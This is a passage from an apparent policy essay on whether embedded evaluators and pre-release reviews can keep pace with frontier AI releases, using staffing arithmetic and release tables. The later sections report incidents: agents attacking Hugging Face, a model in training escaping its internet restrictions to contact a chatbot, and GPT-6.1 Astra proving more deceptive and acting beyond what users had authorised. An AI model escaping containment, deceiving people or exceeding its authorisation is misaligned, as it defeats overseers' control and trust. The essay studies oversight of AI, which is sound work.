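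|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people since October | Internal systems, risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can redact |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Not stated | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic, Accenture | Not stated | Planned work on model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
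| OpenAI, Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert controls in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it | Agreed models and periods; only employees OpenAI has authorised |
| OpenAI, METR | Not stated | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Fixed scope; METR sets priorities within it |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Nothing published about internal-only models |
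| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not stated | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can read raw reasoning and many past transcripts, and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce said this was not comparable to employee-like access. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

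Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the programme's assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

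The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord and not Altman's pledge. He is right that, on the published terms, OpenAI has not kept the pledge, though the pilots may grow into something that fulfills it. Anthropic has come much closer, at least with METR.

### Independence and goodwill

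The risk of capture grows when evaluators share an office with a company's staff. METR's longest stay inside a developer so far gives some reassurance. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, on an assessment that Anthropic regards as separate from its embedded-evaluator commitment, according to ETV Bharat. METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

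So METR was willing to disagree in public with a company that had just hosted it for eleven weeks. Working inside the company improved what METR could say, but the review still came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

The length of the stay probably mattered too. METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during the assessment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A team with only a week would have had to publish whatever it believed when the week ended.

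Money is a more ordinary threat to independence. METR takes no payment from developers, but Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture should not have been Anthropic's first choice. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help when an assessor's staff hope to work at OpenAI.

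Developers can also choose who comes in and whether they stay. METR admitted in its spring Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with companies had shaped the project. METR had offered the companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to leave without public notice. Reuters found in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a lot of control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later made concessions. METR can now publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices at Anthropic without the company's approval, and can publicly challenge redactions.

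The best reply to this objection so far is to let evaluators disclose refusals. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research negotiated similar rights to explain the limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Disclosing a refusal causes the developer some embarrassment, but the evaluator still doesn't get the evidence.

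### Secrets and staff

An evaluator who works inside two rival developers could carry secrets from one to the other. METR now faces this risk, with a team at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. These rules should reduce leaks, but they also make it harder to warn one developer about a fault that METR found at another, which would be one of the main benefits of using the same evaluator at both.

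Even resident teams cannot see everything. Anthropic understandably excludes model architecture, and METR can probably judge most behaviour without it. Redactions are the bigger problem, as they were in METR's autumn report. Transluce will partly address this by giving an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government agency with a duty of secrecy could review such findings more independently, much as bank regulators read examiners' reports that the public never sees.

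The METR team is also too small, according to Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

If each of the six worked the 1,420 hours a year that NRC technical staff average on safety work, the team would supply about 8,500 hours, or about 21 times the 400 hours in the earlier example of ten testers working for a week. A reactor certification takes the NRC about 179,000 hours on average, which would keep the six busy for 21 years. The team has to cover several models a year, as well as training, security and incidents.

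Even narrow questions take many hours. METR's autumn assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week, and most of it went on a single question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they could do a decent job on the few dangers that need inside access most if launch testers covered the rest.

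### Who could stop a launch

None of the published terms let an embedded evaluator halt a training run or a release. A resident inspector can't usually do so alone either, but the NRC can act on the inspector's report. Evaluators at an AI company report to the public and to the company. The closest equivalent to the NRC is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release over safety concerns. Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and no regulator has to act if it does nothing.

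Amodei seems to accept that embedded evaluators alone are not enough. The Decoder reported that in June he called for a government agency that could block or pull dangerous models, citing the FAA as an example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, alongside requirements for testing and auditing. Amodei proposes using the evaluators together with outside tests, as the NRC and the FAA combine inspection with approval.

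Embedded evaluation could match a launch review under fairly demanding conditions. The evaluators would have to test the version customers will get, because people who have followed a model for months may assume they know it. Someone who had not worked inside the company should test it too, much as the ACRS checked the NRC staff's work on NuScale's reactor. CAISI or UK AISI could do this, and would need less time if the embedded team shared its test results.

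A law or a long contract would also have to protect the evaluators' access, so that a developer could not end it after a bad finding. The evaluators would need to publish their main conclusions and open questions by launch day. An agency, or at least a board committee with a duty to act, would have to delay the launch while a serious question remained open.

Apollo's trouble with Opus 4.6 shows why that last condition matters. If Apollo had been working inside Anthropic, it might have started its new experiments months earlier and finished them before 5 February. But if the experiments had still been unfinished, Anthropic could have released the model that day anyway.

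## Whether fast releases rule out thorough review

OpenAI released six major models in less than nine months, from GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A review lasting several months would often end after the company had released a newer model. If that is unavoidable with frontier models, no amount of staff or money would make thorough review possible, because the reports would only cover superseded models.

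Castro (2026) makes a milder version of the argument in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He points out that developing a model often takes months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, and he expects required approval to discourage experimentation.

The argument that fast releases make thorough review impossible combines three claims: models are released faster than reviewers can assess them, holding each launch until its review ends is impractical for developers, and the findings would be out of date when they appeared.

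### OpenAI's release intervals

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 (after GPT-5.1) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The first date comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the next two from Wikiwand's *GPT-5.2*, and the last from Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The median interval is 56 days.

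The intervals depend on which models count. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is 84 days. But the table omits GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which followed GPT-6 Astra within the same month (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The 77-day gap probably includes the period when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

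### How many reviews would run at once

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of reviews in progress:

reviews in progress = review length ÷ release interval

The table applies it to a release every 56 days. The longest review lasts 18 months, the limit that President Trump's 2025 order set for NRC decisions on new reactors. The third column assumes that five developers release models at OpenAI's pace.

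| Review length | In progress, one developer | In progress, five developers | Newer models the developer finishes during one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 business days (28 days) | 0.5 | 2.5 | None |
| Three months (91 days) | 1.6 | 8 | 1 |
| 18 months (548 days) | 9.8 | 49 | 9 |

Ten teams could keep up with OpenAI's releases indefinitely even if each review took 18 months. If each review took 20 business days, one team could keep up and would be idle half the time. Fast releases therefore don't make thorough review impossible, though 18-month reviews of several developers' models would take a lot of teams.

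The number of staff needed depends on the hours of work in each review, not on how long the review lasts. If each of OpenAI's models took as much work as the average NRC design certification, the reviews would need about 820 full-time staff and cost about $390 million a year at the NRC's standard hourly rate. That is 39 times CAISI's annual allocation, but small compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its stock market listing on 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Recruiting 820 qualified people would be much harder than raising the money.

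CAISI had done at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if it began in autumn 2024. If each review took three months, keeping up that rate would mean having about six in progress at any time.

Extra teams would also need better access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Test materials can be expensive too. Chris Canal of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Forty would cost $2 million to $4 million, or at least a fifth of CAISI's annual allocation, although testers could reuse them on later models.

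Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, warns that the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their abilities. Taylor, who established CAISI, wants public, standardised testing tools. These would reduce the staff time each review needs, but some steps can't be sped up.

### What a delay would cost

If developers held every launch until an 18-month review ended, customers would wait through one long gap and then get a new model every 56 days again, with each model arriving 18 months later than it would have without the review.

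METR estimated in November that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, by the end of an 18-month review, the developer's newest model could do tasks 32 times as long as those the reviewed model can do. The ratio would be about 1.8 for a three-month review and about 1.2 for a review of 20 business days. These figures assume that the trend continues and that task length is a fair measure of a model's usefulness.

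The commercial cost depends on which companies have to wait. If the same rule covers every American developer, none of them falls behind the others because of it. Foreign competition is a stronger objection, and Castro points out that customers could still download open-weight models released abroad. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is that long, an 18-month review would leave the newest approved American model six to 12 months behind the Chinese ones, while a three-month review would preserve three to nine months of the lead.

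That argument is good against an 18-month wait for every model, but much weaker against 20 business days. Developers already sell some products later in Europe than elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes some of these delays to data protection rules and finds no strong evidence that the EU AI Act has caused any, though the Act's provisions on general-purpose models were in force for only ten months of the period studied.

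A predictable wait may also be less disruptive than an unpredictable one. The Cato Institute considers FDA-style approval undesirable for fast-moving AI, but acknowledges that the FDA has an established process and must decide on technical grounds. It calls the current American regime seemingly arbitrary and warns that the uncertainty can disrupt businesses that rely on the models. A developer can plan around a 20-business-day wait, but not around a sudden export-control order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June.

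### When findings are out of date

For customers, a review mostly causes either delay or stale findings, not both. If the developer holds the launch until the review is finished, customers wait, but the findings describe the model that is about to go on sale. If the developer launches first, customers don't wait, but the findings arrive after they have started using the model. Critics who object to both the delay and the staleness are therefore counting the same months twice.

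Findings that arrive after release can be useful if the model is still available. GPT-5.5 spent 174 days in ChatGPT, so a three-month review that began on launch day would have finished 83 days before OpenAI removed the model. An 18-month review would have finished more than a year after the removal.

Outdated reviews are a bigger problem inside the developer, because a company waiting for approval to sell one model can still use newer ones in its own research. In the 18-month example, its staff would have nine newer models by the time the review ended, and the reviewers would have spent that time on what was probably the least dangerous of the ten. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

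Fast releases are the best argument that thorough review is impossible. But they only rule out a long review that starts when the model is finished, not one that embedded evaluators start during training.

### Whether developers could slow down

The arithmetic so far assumes a release every 56 days, but developers choose that interval. In early December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved staff from other projects to speed up GPT-5.2, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed. OpenAI executives acknowledged the directive but disputed some of the press's interpretation, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1. Companies can also delay a model because of a safety problem, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

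| Start | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations had access at first, and about 200 from June |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it planned to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | About a week, until 1 October |
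| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the training |

OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The September pause came after a model in training got around its internet restrictions on the 20th and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

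OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did more than its users had authorised without checking with them, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI was also trying to make its models more persistent with difficult tasks, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. Gangwar reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the release was delayed.

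These decisions are hard to see in the release dates. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol despite the August pause, although it might have come sooner without the pause. The 75-day gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly shorter than the longest gap earlier in the year. The companies used most of this time for their own repairs, so a pause did not necessarily give outside testers more days with a model.

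Anthropic's six-week delay is the longest training pause in the table. Scripps News reported that the company was using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to protect its model files better. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reported. The rise is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish a delay, because it covers only one day of trading.

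Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts the strategy behind them, arguing that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set a safety example that is still "woefully inadequate".

Longer pauses are possible. Exame reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios some unreleased models might never reach the public. But neither company had announced a general halt.

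Developers also have strong reasons not to slow down much. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

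The American government is unlikely to impose a general slowdown soon. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) accuses him of regulating AI anyway through the unpublished testing framework.

The interval can change, but a company acting alone will probably not lengthen it by more than a few weeks. A rule covering every American developer could lengthen it further, though foreign competition would limit how far.

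Amodei has proposed one such rule, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its next frontier models, except for safety work, according to Diario TI. The critical path in the worked example took 36 working days, or about 50 calendar days, so it would fit within a 60-day wait. Adding the laboratory trial would bring it to 51 working days, or about 71 calendar days, which would fit within a 90-day wait. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, which would end before the team in the example had finished designing its new experiment.

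### Thresholds, staged access and model families

Policies between a one-week test and a long review of every model answer different parts of the impossibility argument.

| Policy | Workload | Delay | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review only above a capability threshold | Answers it while few models qualify | Helps only models below the threshold | Does not answer it |
| Staged access | Does not answer it | Answers it for early users | Answers it if the review ends before general release |
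| One full review per model family | Answers it | Answers it for later versions | Answers it only if testers check each version |

The White House framework apparently uses a threshold. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials ask developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and cites a Politico report that cheaper models would be exempt. If a developer needed a full review only when the length of tasks its models could complete had doubled, it would need about three reviews a year instead of six or seven, at METR's estimated rate. One team could just about keep up if each review took three months.

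But a fixed threshold would save work only briefly. At the same rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, so ordinary models would soon pass a threshold that only the best model passes today. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload again, but it makes little sense if the threshold marks where models become dangerous.

Diario TI reported that Amodei wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds and has not proposed any values himself. An agency is a better choice than Congress because, as Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Congress can take several years to act.

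Staged access, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, lets a review continue while a limited group uses the model. With a three-month review, selected partners could start on the first day and the public at the end. The partners' use would also show reviewers some faults that no test had covered. But the partners take on the risk of using a model before its review is finished, and they get a powerful tool before their competitors. A developer that publishes its model's files cannot use staged access.

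Reviewing models by family would resemble the FAA's treatment of the 737. Reviewers would study GPT-6 Astra thoroughly and give later GPT-6 models short retests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 392 days after GPT-5. At that pace, a team that spent three months reviewing each whole-numbered generation would spend less than a quarter of its time on full reviews.

A weakness of reviewing one model thoroughly and only retesting later models in its family is that a later model can behave worse. Judging by its name, GPT-6.1 Astra belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more deceptive and more likely to go beyond its instructions. A thorough review of GPT-6 Astra would not have caught that, so the retests would have had to.
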